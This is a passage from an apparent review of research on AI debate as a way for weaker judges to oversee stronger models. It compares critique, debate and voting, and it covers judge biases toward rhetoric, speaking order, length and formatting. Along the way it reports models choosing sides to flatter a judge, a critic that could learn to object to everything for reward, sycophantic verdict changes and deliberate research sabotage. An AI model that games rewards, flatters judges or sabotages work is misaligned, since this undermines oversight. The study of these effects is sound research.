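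Khan and colleagues accept that their results apply only where advocates can support their claims with evidence the judge can trust. Without the quotation checker, an advocate for the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer was right, and a judge who had not read the real story could not tell. They suggest that debates on other subjects would need equivalents of the checker, such as simulators for mathematics or experimental data for physics. Facts that a model learned in training and cannot trace to a source would be hard to verify in any of these ways. Quotations also lose most of their value when the judge can read the whole text, and the benefit of debate is then much less certain.

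## The view that a single critique or a vote does as well

Debate can give the judge new facts when the advocates quote from a text that the judge cannot see. If everyone has the same material, the judge could in principle check an answer alone, so a debate has to help in some other way. A more sceptical view is that methods that need less computation supply most of that help, and that the speeches in which the two sides answer each other add little. One independent critic may notice an error that the judge missed, or several models may vote and cancel out one another's errors.

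The view draws on experiments that Kenton and colleagues published in 2024, in which debate no longer clearly beat the judge alone once everyone saw the same material. But none of their formats included a critic that was free to agree, so the results do not show what such a critic might add.

### What one critic can add

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 of them correctly, and a judge has to accept or reject each answer. Working alone, the judge accepts 54 of the right answers and rejects 16 of the 40 wrong ones, so 70 of its verdicts are correct. A critic reviewing the same answers objects to 32 of the wrong ones and 9 of the right ones. A judge that always follows the critic accepts 51 right answers and rejects 32 wrong ones, so 83 of its verdicts are correct. A judge that ignores the critic still gets 70 right, however good the critic is.

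A judge that checks each objection can do better than one that accepts them all. If it recognises five of the nine mistaken objections, it reaches 88 correct verdicts. A rebuttal from the proposer could help the judge recognise them, but it could improve at most nine verdicts here. It would not help with the eight wrong answers that the critic approved, because the proposer has no reason to point out its own mistakes. A convincing defence of a wrong answer could also persuade the judge to reject some of the 32 good objections.

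Researchers often score such verdicts by macro-F1 instead of accuracy. They treat right and wrong answers as two classes and calculate an F1 score for each. The formula is F1 = 2c / (2c + f + m), where c is the number of answers the judge correctly puts in the class, f is the number it puts there by mistake, and m is the number it wrongly leaves out. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two scores. For right answers, the judge working alone has an F1 of 108 / (108 + 24 + 6), or 78.3%.

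| Judge | Accuracy | F1, right answers | F1, wrong answers | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 60% | 75.0% | 0% | 37.5% |
| Works alone | 70% | 78.3% | 51.6% | 64.9% |
| Follows the critic | 83% | 85.7% | 79.0% | 82.4% |

A judge that accepts every answer has an accuracy of 60%, but its macro-F1 is very low because it never catches a mistake. The critic raises accuracy by 13 percentage points and macro-F1 by about 17, so gains on the two measures are not directly comparable.

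### Five pairings of debater and judge

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested a critic of this kind on tasks where the judge could see the problem and the proposed answer. In each of five pairings, one copy of a stronger model wrote an answer, another copy agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The tasks were 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, which the researchers graded with hidden tests, and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle requires the solver to work out a rule from examples of coloured grids and produce the next grid exactly.

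Compared with open consultancy, where the proposer defends its answer unopposed, debate raised macro-F1 substantially in three pairings and made no clear difference in the other two.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 10.5 to 17.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 6.1 to 22.7 |
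| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 6.2 to 25.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | −0.9 to 3.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | −3.4 to 3.1 |

The paper gives the range of gains as 7 to 16 points because the first pairing gained only 7.3 when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. The researchers estimate that the last two results make a gain of more than about three to five points unlikely, but these results do not prove that debate had no effect.

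Most of the improvement came from catching wrong answers. In the three pairings that improved, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted was 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points lower with debate than with consultancy, while the share of right answers it rejected barely changed. This matters for training, where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

Opus 4.5 was a partial exception. When it saw an answer without any speeches, it tended to reject right answers to puzzles it could not solve itself. The critic's opening speech raised the judge's acceptance of right answers by 33.3 percentage points and of wrong ones by 8.5. An independent second opinion helped this judge mainly by giving it a reason to trust right answers.

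Elasky and colleagues then removed the rebuttals, so the judge read the answer and one speech by the critic instead of four speeches by both sides. In the three pairings that gained, the shorter version did as well as the full debate, and the two led to the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. One likely reason is that these critics seldom invented faults in correct answers, so rebuttals had few mistaken objections to expose.

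### Why the critique helped some judges and not others

Every debater in the study was better at checking answers than at producing them. The models solved 60% to 74% of the problems but classified 76% to 91% of proposed answers correctly. The two pairings without a gain also had this advantage, so it cannot explain why only the others improved.

The pairings differed in whether the critic classified answers better than the judge did when the judge saw only the answer. The critic did slightly worse than the judge in the gpt-oss pairing and only 0.7 points better in the smaller Qwen pairing. In such cases, the judge has little or nothing to gain by following the critic. In the example of the 100 answers, a judge that gave 83 correct verdicts alone would still give 83 if it adopted all the critic's verdicts.

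Elasky and colleagues also reran the Qwen3.5-122B debates with a judge as strong as the critic. They kept the same speeches and changed only the judge and its instructions. The table gives macro-F1 in each case.

| What the judge reads | Weaker judge, original instructions | Weaker judge, simpler instructions | Stronger judge, original instructions | Stronger judge, simpler instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
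| Answer only | 66.1% | 74.6% | 80.1% | 78.8% |
| Answer and its defence | 69.2% | 77.4% | 80.5% | 82.0% |
| Answer and one critique | 84.6% | 84.7% | 84.7% | 84.6% |
| Full debate | 83.3% | 84.7% | 83.7% | 83.9% |

Both judges score about 84% with a critique, whichever set of instructions they get. Almost all the variation is in their scores without one. With the original instructions, the gain from debate over consultancy is 14.0 points for the weaker judge and 3.3 for the stronger one. With the simpler instructions, the stronger judge's gain is 1.9 points, which is not statistically significant.

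The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example of its own. This made the weaker judge too likely to reject right answers, which lowered its score in consultancy and made debate look better by comparison. But the simpler instructions lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores, partly because it more often failed to give its verdict in the required form.

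The judge also has to check the critic's claims. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a programming problem that asks for a tree, a branching structure of n connected points, whose subtree sizes add up to a given total s. The proposer's program treated a request as impossible only if s was less than n. The true minimum is 2n − 1, reached when all the other points are attached directly to the root. The root's subtree then has n points, and each of the other n − 1 subtrees has one.

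Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample inputs, drew up a table of checks and accepted the program. In the version with a critic, the critic stated the true minimum and suggested trying n = 3 and s = 3. The judge worked out that the smallest possible total for three points is 5, saw that the program would accept an impossible request, and rejected the program. The judge only had to confirm one small claim rather than solve the whole problem.

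In a debate with the gpt-oss models, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when n was 0. The judge did not read the code carefully enough. It drew up a table that included a special rule for that case, which the program did not have, and confidently dismissed the objection.

Elasky and colleagues reviewed samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had done its own checking. In the three pairings that gained, judges did so in 91% to 100% of the debates. The gpt-oss judge checked its verdict in 82% of consultancies but 31% of debates, and the Qwen3-4B judge did so in 67% of consultancies and 53% of debates. With a critic present, these two judges more often summarised the speakers' claims without testing them.

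Five pairings are a small sample. In the same two pairings, the critic had no advantage and the judge did not check objections, so the experiment cannot show which of these mattered or whether either alone would have prevented a gain. The pairings that gained also used more capable models. Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis, and they advise testing debate on a small set of answers already known to be right or wrong before using it for grading. The test should compare the critic's verdicts with the judge's, and somebody should read a few transcripts to see whether the judge verifies objections.

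The judge also contributed fairly little in the successful pairings. Its macro-F1 with a critique was within three points of the critic's own, so adopting the critic's verdict would have given nearly the same result. A separate judge matters more when the critic might be dishonest, and none of these critics had a reason to mislead. The results therefore support getting an honest second opinion more strongly than using a judge to supervise untrusted models.

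A critique also helps only if its objection bears on the verdict. In pilot debates on mathematics, models often reached the right final answer through steps that made no sense. The judge had to rule only on the final answer, so a critic that correctly attacked one of those steps could mislead the judge into rejecting a right answer. Elasky and colleagues therefore left mathematics out of their main results and suggest grading each step separately.

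They also checked whether the judge simply benefits from more computation. On the programming problems, they replaced the critic with a second consultant, which wrote and defended its own answer without seeing the first. The judge then classified both answers. For the larger Qwen pairing, macro-F1 rose from 69.5% with one consultant to 71.7% with two, a gain that could easily be due to chance. For the smaller pairing, it fell from 69.4% to 63.8%. The second consultant was not an adequate substitute for the critic, but the researchers did not test whether a vote among several judges would have been.

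### The negative results of February 2026

Three months earlier, Elasky and Nakasako had published much less encouraging results. They used smaller models, with GPT-5-nano judging GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-4B judging Qwen3-8B. In half of the 16 conditions, two proposers each gave an answer, and the judge could accept both, one or neither. Judges were less accurate with debate than with consultancy in 11 conditions, equally accurate in four and more accurate in one. In nearly every condition, judges who saw only the answers, with no speeches, did at least as well as with either format.

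The worst result came from coding tasks with two GPT-5-mini proposers. The judge accepted 30% of wrong answers when it saw only the programs, 39% after consultancy and 90% after debate. When both programs were wrong, 62% of its verdicts were correct after consultancy and 11% after debate. Elasky and Nakasako suggested that a judge that sees two confident debaters answer each other's objections assumes at least one of them is right.

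By May, the researchers had instead traced the high error rate to faulty tests and unclear instructions in BigCodeBench, the source of the coding tasks. One task requires a series of dates that includes both the first and last day, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates. The original test expected nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, the judge accepted them, and the test marked them wrong. The researchers had already repaired some tasks before the February experiments, but a later review of all 1,140 tasks flagged problems in 646.

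Faulty tests make the 90% figure an unreliable measure of how easily debate misleads a judge, but they don't explain the results on the ARC puzzles, where an answer is right only if it matches the correct grid. Debate mostly failed to beat consultancy there too, and showing the answers without speeches did as well as the best format. This may be because the models were weaker, since the pairings that gained in May were also the most capable ones. Neither study found that an exchange of speeches improved on the simplest form of help.

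The same doubt applies to longer, messier work. *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, November 2026) reported that debate gave little to no benefit over a lone judge in detecting deliberately flawed research.

### How much a vote can add

A vote is the other alternative that takes less work than a debate. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4% of the time. With five such judges, the majority is right 83.7% of the time. Nobody has to write or read arguments, and all the judges can work at once.

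Language models rarely make independent errors, though. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asked the same model to judge the same pairs of answers several times and measured how strongly its errors were correlated. The correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 for Qwen3 models and between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax models, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. At a correlation of 0.7, the formula they use predicts that a majority vote of three judges, each 70% accurate, will be right only 70.4% of the time. The formula predicted the accuracy of their actual juries to within two percentage points.

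In one test, taking five votes instead of one raised the smallest Qwen model's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. That is weak evidence against voting, because independent votes help only when each voter is right more than half the time. Juries of different models also gained less than they would have if their errors were independent, because different models tend to make some of the same mistakes when they read the same question under the same instructions.

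A critique can avoid this limit because the critic gives a reason as well as a vote. If three judges overlook the same flaw in a program, adding a fourth that also overlooks it doesn't change the outcome, but a critic that supplies an input on which the program fails can change every judge's verdict.

### Discussion compared with a vote

Most direct comparisons between debate and voting concern round-table discussion. Any gain from it could come from the exchange itself or just from having several answers to choose from. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) conclude in *Debate or Vote* that voting accounts for nearly all of the gain.

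Their mathematical model gives each agent a degree of belief in the right answer, which the agent updates after hearing the others. Under their assumptions, this belief is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next round equals its current value. Individual agents may change their minds in either direction, but discussion does not make them more accurate on average.

Suppose an agent is 60% confident in the right answer and hears from a colleague who gives the right answer 60% of the time. The agent's confidence rises to 70% if the colleague gives the right answer and falls to 45% otherwise. Its expected confidence afterwards is (0.6 × 70%) + (0.4 × 45%) = 60%, the same as before. A vote can still improve the group's result, because several agents that are each right more than half the time are likely to have a correct majority.

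The result depends on the agents giving one another's answers equal weight as evidence. A right answer that comes with a better argument may be more persuasive. In the example, if hearing the right answer raised the agent's confidence to 75% and hearing a wrong one lowered it only to 50%, its expected confidence would be 65%, and discussion would help. Choi and colleagues also analyse a more general case in which average belief can change. Their experiments fit the simpler model, which suggests that the agents they tested gained little from one another's arguments. Irving and colleagues were relying on true arguments having this kind of advantage, and they also expected a judge to examine the arguments instead of counting votes.

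*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) compared how well single models, votes and discussions judge whether another model has answered a question correctly. The study used 16 small models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and collected 64,824 verdicts for each setup on problems in mathematics, science and general reasoning. The best single judge, Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time when it gave its verdict in a word or two with no reasoning.

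To test voting, the paper formed every possible panel of three from the five best judges. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time. The paper concludes that a single judge is more accurate than any panel or debate. These figures don't quite show that, because the best panel scored 0.06 percentage points higher than the single judge, but that gain is too small to distinguish from chance and requires three model calls instead of one.

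In the discussions, three agents each gave a verdict, then criticised and revised their verdicts for up to five rounds. If they still disagreed, the majority decided. The best discussion, among three copies of Qwen3-4B, was right 87.04% of the time, compared with 87.81% for the same model alone. Discussions between different models did worse, and the best of them scored 3.29 percentage points below its strongest member. Laddha and colleagues think a confident agent with the wrong verdict sometimes persuaded an agent that had been right.

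The judges in these experiments could see the reference answer, so they mostly had to compare two answers and had little to argue about. Discussion has more room to help when no reference exists. The researchers also did not match the amount of computation each method used. But this makes the discussion's result look worse, because it used more computation than the single judge and was still less accurate.

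### When the judge is the strongest model

A strong judge can make debate look effective because it knows more than the debaters. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (Bilgin, Sami and Licato, 2026) compares several ways of settling a round-table discussion. In one, the group accepts the first answer that wins a majority. In another, a GPT-5-mini judge scores each agent's reasoning on eight criteria, such as evidence and logical structure, and the answer with the highest average score leads. If the leading answer changes between the first two rounds, the majority decides instead.

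The table gives their results on 100 questions from MMLU, averaged over five runs. Phi-4-mini is a much smaller model than GPT-5-mini.

| Method | Phi-4-mini agents | GPT-5-mini agents |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 55.0% | 90.8% |
| Three agents, majority | 60.4% | 91.2% |
| Three agents, GPT-5-mini as judge | 67.2% | 91.2% |

With small agents, the judge improves on a majority vote by nearly seven percentage points. But a user with access to GPT-5-mini could ask it the question directly and be right 90.8% of the time. When GPT-5-mini plays every role, the judge does not improve on the majority vote. The improvement with small agents is therefore at least partly due to the judge's greater ability, and it is little evidence of how well a judge can supervise models stronger than itself.

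Yang and colleagues' debates between pairs of judges have a similar problem. When they paired the small model Qwen3-4B with the much stronger GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 24.3 percentage points after the first round and reached 89.7%, but GLM-5.1 alone was right 90.0% of the time. The researchers also caution that their program counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A and did not record how often this happened, so some of the rise may not come from the exchange.

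The fairest way to compare a discussion with a vote is to give both the same number of tokens. In tests by Bilgin and colleagues, one Phi-4-mini agent wrote 269 tokens per question, while the discussion that ended with a majority vote used 1,393. With about the same number of tokens, the small model could have answered five times independently and taken a vote. The paper does not include that comparison, so the rise in accuracy from 55.0% to 60.4% may come from having more answers and not from the discussion. On questions about legal contracts, a single GPT-5-mini agent was right 83.4% of the time, compared with 80.6% for three agents deciding by majority, and used well under half as many tokens.

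They propose a rule for stopping a discussion early. It measures disagreement by the entropy H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of agents that support answer i. H is 0 when all agents agree and 2 when they divide evenly among four answers. The discussion stops once H is below a threshold that rises with the number of agents. For questions with four options, the threshold is about 0.69 for three agents, so the discussion continues after a split of two to one (H = 0.92). The threshold is about 1.25 for seven agents, so the discussion ends after a split of five to two (H = 0.86).

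With seven Phi-4-mini agents on MMLU-Pro, a harder question set with ten options per question, this rule reached 45.0% accuracy with 3,150 tokens. Stopping at the first majority reached 43.2% with 4,801. The difference in accuracy is small for 100 questions, but the rule used about a third fewer tokens. This fits the wider pattern in these studies, where later rounds use many tokens and correct few answers.

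### What training might change

Supporters of debate can reply that these experiments test only how debate affects individual verdicts, whereas the original proposal uses verdicts to train the debaters. Rebuttals that make no difference to a verdict might still affect what a model learns. Elasky and colleagues accept this limit on their results. They suggest that current debaters may lack the skill to use the later rounds, and that training might teach it.

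The need for rebuttals may also grow. A critic that earns a reward whenever the judge rejects an answer may learn to object to everything if nobody can reply. In the example of the 100 answers, the nine mistaken objections could become 40 or more, and a judge that followed them would reject most of the 60 right answers. A proposer that could reply could show the judge that an objection is false, which would make false objections less rewarding. The critics in the May experiments received no such reward and rarely invented faults, so rebuttals had little to correct.

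The February study offers some evidence that pressure to win could help. Elasky and Nakasako had each debater write four versions of a speech and kept the one with the highest score. On the ARC puzzles with one GPT-5-mini proposer, this raised the judge's accuracy in debate from 72.6% to 80.1%, while accuracy in consultancy fell from 78.0% to 75.0%. This was the only condition in which accuracy was higher in debate than in consultancy. But with one proposer on the coding tasks, selection helped consultancy more than debate, by about two percentage points for both model families.

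Selecting speeches doesn't change the proposer's answer, whereas training against a critic could also teach the proposer to write answers with fewer mistakes. Even if a single critique is enough to judge an existing answer, a full debate might still be worthwhile as a way to produce better ones.

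## The view that judges reward persuasion over truth

Critics of debate doubt that exposing a flaw in the other side's argument is enough to win. The judge must also recognise that the flaw matters, and may instead side with whoever sounds more expert, says more or speaks last. Training on such verdicts would teach advocates to do these things, and winning would be weak evidence that an advocate is right.

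In the example of the two clinics, the pro agent had no good answer to the point about evening hours. It could still have called last year's record a "longitudinal internal control" and repeated that missed appointments waste doctors' time. A judge who mistook the term for expertise might have approved the plan. This failure differs from an obfuscated argument, where nobody can find the flaw, because the con agent has pointed out the flaw and the judge still decides wrongly.

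Truth has some advantage in persuasion, but the advantage may shrink as speakers become more persuasive. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), human persuaders did significantly better when they argued for a true claim. AI persuaders were more persuasive overall, but they did not do significantly better with true claims. Nobody argued the other side in that study. In debates, however, Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive advocates gained more from being right.

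### Rhetoric in debates about detective stories

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues tested whether rhetoric sways human judges when an opponent is present. They built debates from four short detective stories with known culprits. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears at a party. One AI advocate accused the culprit, a guest whose pointed heels left marks in the carpet. The other accused an innocent colonel whose large coat pockets could have hidden the necklace. Each side described the events, made its case and gave a rebuttal. Both could use the whole story but could not invent facts. The judges read only the debate.

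The researchers then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal so that the speeches kept measuring everything against a fact from the opening, described ordinary facts in technical language, relied on a common fallacy, or made the case at greater length. They wrote two versions of each change for the correct side and two for the incorrect side. Each story therefore had 16 altered debates and one original, for a total of 68 debates.

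Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and earned a small bonus for naming the culprit. The first speaker was chosen by 66.9% of judges when the first speaker's side had the altered speeches and by 49.7% when the second speaker's side had them. The average shift towards the altered side was half the difference, or 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2).

The estimates for the four changes ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points. None was statistically significant alone, because only 72 to 76 people judged each change. The study found no evidence that one change works better than another.

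The debates were also selected for persuasive rhetoric. Six AI models judged each altered debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model switched to the altered side and none switched away from it. Otherwise they regenerated it. The 8.6 points were therefore measured on rhetoric that had already worked on at least one model, and ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. But developers select speeches in much the same way if they have an advocate write many drafts and keep the most persuasive one.

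The unaltered debates make the result harder to interpret. Of the 72 people who judged one, 70.8% chose the first speaker, slightly more than when the first speaker's side had the altered speeches. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the changes helped the second speaker a great deal and the first speaker not at all, but 72 people are too few to establish this.

Judges named the culprit about 51% of the time with or without altered speeches, because the researchers altered speeches for the right and wrong sides equally often. Real advocates may not use rhetoric so evenly. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time, and rhetoric adds nine percentage points to the chance of winning for the side that uses it. If only the advocate for the wrong answer uses it, accuracy falls to 61%. If both advocates use it, the effects may cancel out, but a developer who trains on the verdicts still rewards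 both for rhetoric.

An accuracy of 51% also means these judges learned very little from the debates. Human judges did far better with the hidden science-fiction stories, where the advocates could usually quote a passage that settled the question. Judges may be easier to sway when they have no firm basis for a decision, so the shift might be smaller where the evidence is stronger. Even judges who rated their confidence six or seven out of seven were right less than half the time.

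### Whether an opponent or a quotation check would help

Supporters of debate can reply that an opponent has an incentive to point out empty rhetoric. Liu and colleagues did not test this. They kept the other side's speeches unchanged from the original debate, so the opponent never responded to the new wording.

Their questionnaire gives some indirect evidence. After the verdict, 88 of the 297 people who had read an altered debate correctly named the altered side. Of these 88, 48% had voted for that side, compared with 63% of the rest. Noticing the rhetoric may have helped them resist it, but people who had already rejected a side may also have been readier to call it biased. Many readers could not tell whether a debate had been altered, since 49% of those who read an unaltered debate also reported noticing bias.

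Judges who identified the altered side were no more accurate than the rest (52% compared with 51%). They discounted the rhetoric whether or not the side that used it was right. An opponent who points out rhetoric could lead judges to do the same, and an honest advocate might lose for using jargon.

Checking quotations is a better-tested safeguard, and it helped the judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments. But Liu's advocates used true facts throughout, so the altered speeches would have passed a quotation check.

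The longer speeches differed in content as well as presentation. They included a further reason for the accusation, supported by facts from the story. A judge who gave that reason some weight was not necessarily making a mistake.

### The second speaker's advantage

The order of speeches can also decide a debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, before their experiment with 507 people. Four models debated 145 questions with no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

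Each pair of models held 290 sequential debates, in which the second speaker always had the last word. If order made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145 of them, and 162 or more wins would be statistically significant. In five of the six pairs, the second speaker won far more often than chance would explain.

Earlier models had the same tendency when they judged debates between people. Liu, Liu and He (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, used debates from a website where the audience votes for a winner, and chose a set in which the side that spoke last had won exactly half the time. With the sides labelled A and B, GPT-3.5 picked the last speaker 64% of the time. It also favoured whichever side its instructions named second. Some labels also had a large effect. When the sides were labelled 1 and −1, it usually chose −1, even if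 the other side had spoken last.

In *Debatrix* (2024), GPT-4 judged debates among four teams and always chose one of the two teams that spoke in the second half, usually the last. The paper suggests that the last speaker seems more convincing because it can refute the others without facing a rebuttal. Human audiences may react similarly. On one debate website, always picking the last speaker as the winner would have matched the audience's vote 67.5% of the time.

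Speaking first may be an advantage in other settings. Liu's human judges were right 63% of the time when the advocate accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that advocate spoke second. However, each story used only one speaking order, so the two stories in which the correct advocate spoke first may have been easier. *When Order Matters* (2026) reports a first-speaker bias in round-table discussions where agents answer in turn.

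Kenton and colleagues found that sequential and simultaneous debates gave similar accuracy. Judges could still favor the second speaker, because this bias need not change average accuracy. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time when the right side speaks second and 60% when it speaks first. If each side speaks second equally often, the judge's average accuracy is 70%, the same as that of an unbiased judge who is right 70% of the time in either order.

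### What swapping the order achieves

Researchers have tested order swapping more than the other remedies, though mostly on pairs of answers without a debate. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, had five models compare two answers in both orders and declare a tie if the verdicts differed. On MT-Bench, a set of ordinary chatbot questions, agreement with people rose slightly for all five models, but the gain was significant only for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which went from 63.5% to 68.2%.

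Judging each pair of answers in both orders, and recording a tie when the two verdicts differ, lowered every model's score on LLMBar by between 1.5 and 11.1 percentage points. In each LLMBar pair, one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal, so a tie is always wrong. When the verdicts differed, the method discarded a correct one, because swapping the order cannot show which of the two is right.

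Soumik found almost no average preference for either position when the two answers were identical. Order could still matter, because a judge may switch towards the first answer on some questions and towards the second on others, and these switches cancel out in the average.

### Length, formatting and rubrics

In early experiments, Khan and colleagues could not tell whether a change had improved their debates or whether the judge just preferred longer arguments. Soumik measured this preference by pairing each answer with a version about 2.8 times as long that added detail but no new facts. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so 0 means no preference.

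| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for the formatted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

The last column compares plain prose with the same content in Markdown, a simple code for headings, lists and bold type. Four of the five judges chose the formatted version in 73% to 97% of cases, while two people who looked at 30 of the pairs chose it 57% of the time on average. Word limits remove most of the advantage of length in a debate, but they don't stop an advocate from adding headings and lists. A developer can remove the formatting before the judge reads the speeches.

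Long arguments can be harder for a judge to assess, as well as more persuasive. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025), models ranked the arguments within debates. With simple instructions, they did best on short arguments and worse on long ones. Worked examples and instructions to reason step by step reduced the problem.

Another proposed remedy is a rubric, which makes the judge assess specific qualities before deciding. Liu and colleagues suggest that human judges could use a checklist covering evidence, logic and replies to the opponent, but they did not test one. Soumik tested a rubric with five criteria on AI judges, though not in a debate. Used alone, the rubric changed the judges' agreement with people on MT-Bench by −1.0 to +2.2 points, and none of the changes was significant.

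The rubric had a larger effect when combined with step-by-step reasoning and order swapping. The combination raised Claude Sonnet 4 from 58.0% to 69.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 63.5% to 71.0%, but on LLMBar it lowered Llama from 66.5% to 53.5%. Because the effect depends on the judge and the task, a developer has to test the combination with the judge and task they plan to use.

*Debatrix* comes closer to testing a rubric on debates. Its judge analyses separate aspects of a debate before reaching an overall verdict, which consistently improved its predictions of who had won. However, the winner of a human debate is not necessarily right, so the judge may partly have become better at predicting which speaker people found persuasive.

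A checklist that directs judges to the evidence might not be enough. Among Liu's participants who explained their verdicts, those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. The difference was large for the stolen necklace, where the heel marks pointed to the culprit, but reversed in a story about a missing football player. In the altered debates, people who relied on physical evidence chose the altered side 69% of the time, so focusing on evidence did not keep them from being swayed by the rhetoric.

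### Defending a side the model believes

Advocates may also win by appealing to the judge's existing views. To examine this, Carro and colleagues first established the views of each of their four models. They asked each model every question five times, took its most common answer as its view, and dropped any question on which some model changed its answer when the question was reworded. This left 145 of the 300 questions.

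Before a sequential debate, a model read a description of the judge and chose which side to defend. The researchers gave the judge values that conflicted with the model's own view. For example, a model that put duty first might face a vindictive judge who favoured taking the law into one's own hands. The models often switched to the side that suited the judge, but they rarely abandoned their own view when they had no description.

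The judge in the actual debates was told to be objective and did not play the character described. The experiment therefore shows which side models choose when trying to persuade, not whether this strategy works. The result is still a warning for designs that let an advocate choose its side. If a critic is free to choose, its objection is evidence against an answer only if it objects because it assesses the answer as wrong. If it objects because the judge seems sceptical, its choice adds nothing to what the judge already thought.

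Carro and colleagues also found that all four models were more persuasive when they defended their own views. Each model had a higher Elo rating in debates where it argued for its view than in debates where it argued against it, and the same was true in consultancy. The researchers take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

Yet the arguments that models wrote against their own views received better ratings for quality. For each question, GPT-5-chat compared single arguments by the same model, one for that model's view and one against it, without being told which was which. It more often chose the argument against the model's view as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to include more evidence and more attacks on the other side.

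Both findings can hold because the judges had different tasks. Claude 3.5 Haiku read whole debates and decided which position should win. GPT-5-chat compared isolated arguments on set criteria, without having to say which position was right. A well-written case for an unpopular position can therefore rate highly in the second task and lose in the first.

The judge's own leanings probably contributed. In the simultaneous debates, Haiku judged each question 24 times, with different advocates and orders, and on average 84.5% of its verdicts on a question favoured the same position. Random verdicts would average about 58%. If the debaters tended to share Haiku's view of a dilemma, a model defending its own belief would often have been defending Haiku's too, and could have won with a weaker argument.

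Carro and colleagues offer another explanation, based on research with people. Lying takes mental effort and often produces longer, more elaborate accounts, which a reader may think are better. They doubt that this applies to language models. Either way, the questions had no right answers, so the advantage they found depends on what a model believes rather than on what is true. A model that sincerely held a false belief might have the same advantage.

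### Stronger advocates in hard legal cases

A debate is useful only if arguments can change the judge's mind, so being open to persuasion is not a defect in itself. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) describe a good legal decision-maker as one who changes their mind when they hear a strong argument but does not simply agree with the more skilful lawyer.

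The study used 15 appeal cases from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales in which the judges had disagreed, so that both outcomes were defensible. Four models wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Twenty judge set-ups, which included some models at two levels of reasoning, then read the facts and one argument from each side, with no rebuttals.

Each advocate argued a randomly chosen side, so each should have won half its cases if skill made no difference. Suttle and Lillis define a judge's persuadability for a pair of advocates as |m₁ − m₂| / 2n, where m₁ and m₂ are the advocates' wins against each other and n is the number of cases. If one advocate wins 75 cases out of 100 and the other wins 25, persuadability is 50 / 200 = 0.25. It ranges from 0, when they win equally often, to 0.5, when one always wins.

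Every judge was persuadable to some degree. Across all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won an average of 58% to 70% of cases, depending on the judge. In the most uneven pairings, it won 63% to 90%.

A low score can mean that the judge relies on its own analysis of the case, or that it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one. Suttle and Lillis used two more tests to distinguish between these explanations. In one, they reversed the order of the arguments. In the other, they had the judge decide from the facts alone, then gave it the facts again with a single argument for the opposite result. The table shows five of the judges, with GPT-5-nano at its lowest reasoning setting.

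| Judge | Stronger advocate's win rate, most uneven pairing | Verdict changed with the order | Verdict changed after one opposing argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 72% | 35% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5-nano | 63% | 58% | 82% |

The first three judges look equally persuadable in the first column, but Mistral changed its verdict far more often in the other two tests. GPT-5-nano seems the hardest to persuade, but changing the order reversed more than half its verdicts. It had no consistent preference for either position, so a check for average position bias would have missed the problem. DeepSeek was fairly stable when the order changed, but it gave the stronger advocate nearly every win in its most uneven pairing.

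Hearing both sides did protect some judges against a different weakness, giving in to a user who disputes their decision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict 55% of the time when it saw its own earlier decision followed by a user's argument against it, but only 11% of the time when it saw the same kind of argument without that decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. With two opposing advocates, the model has no single user's position to adopt.

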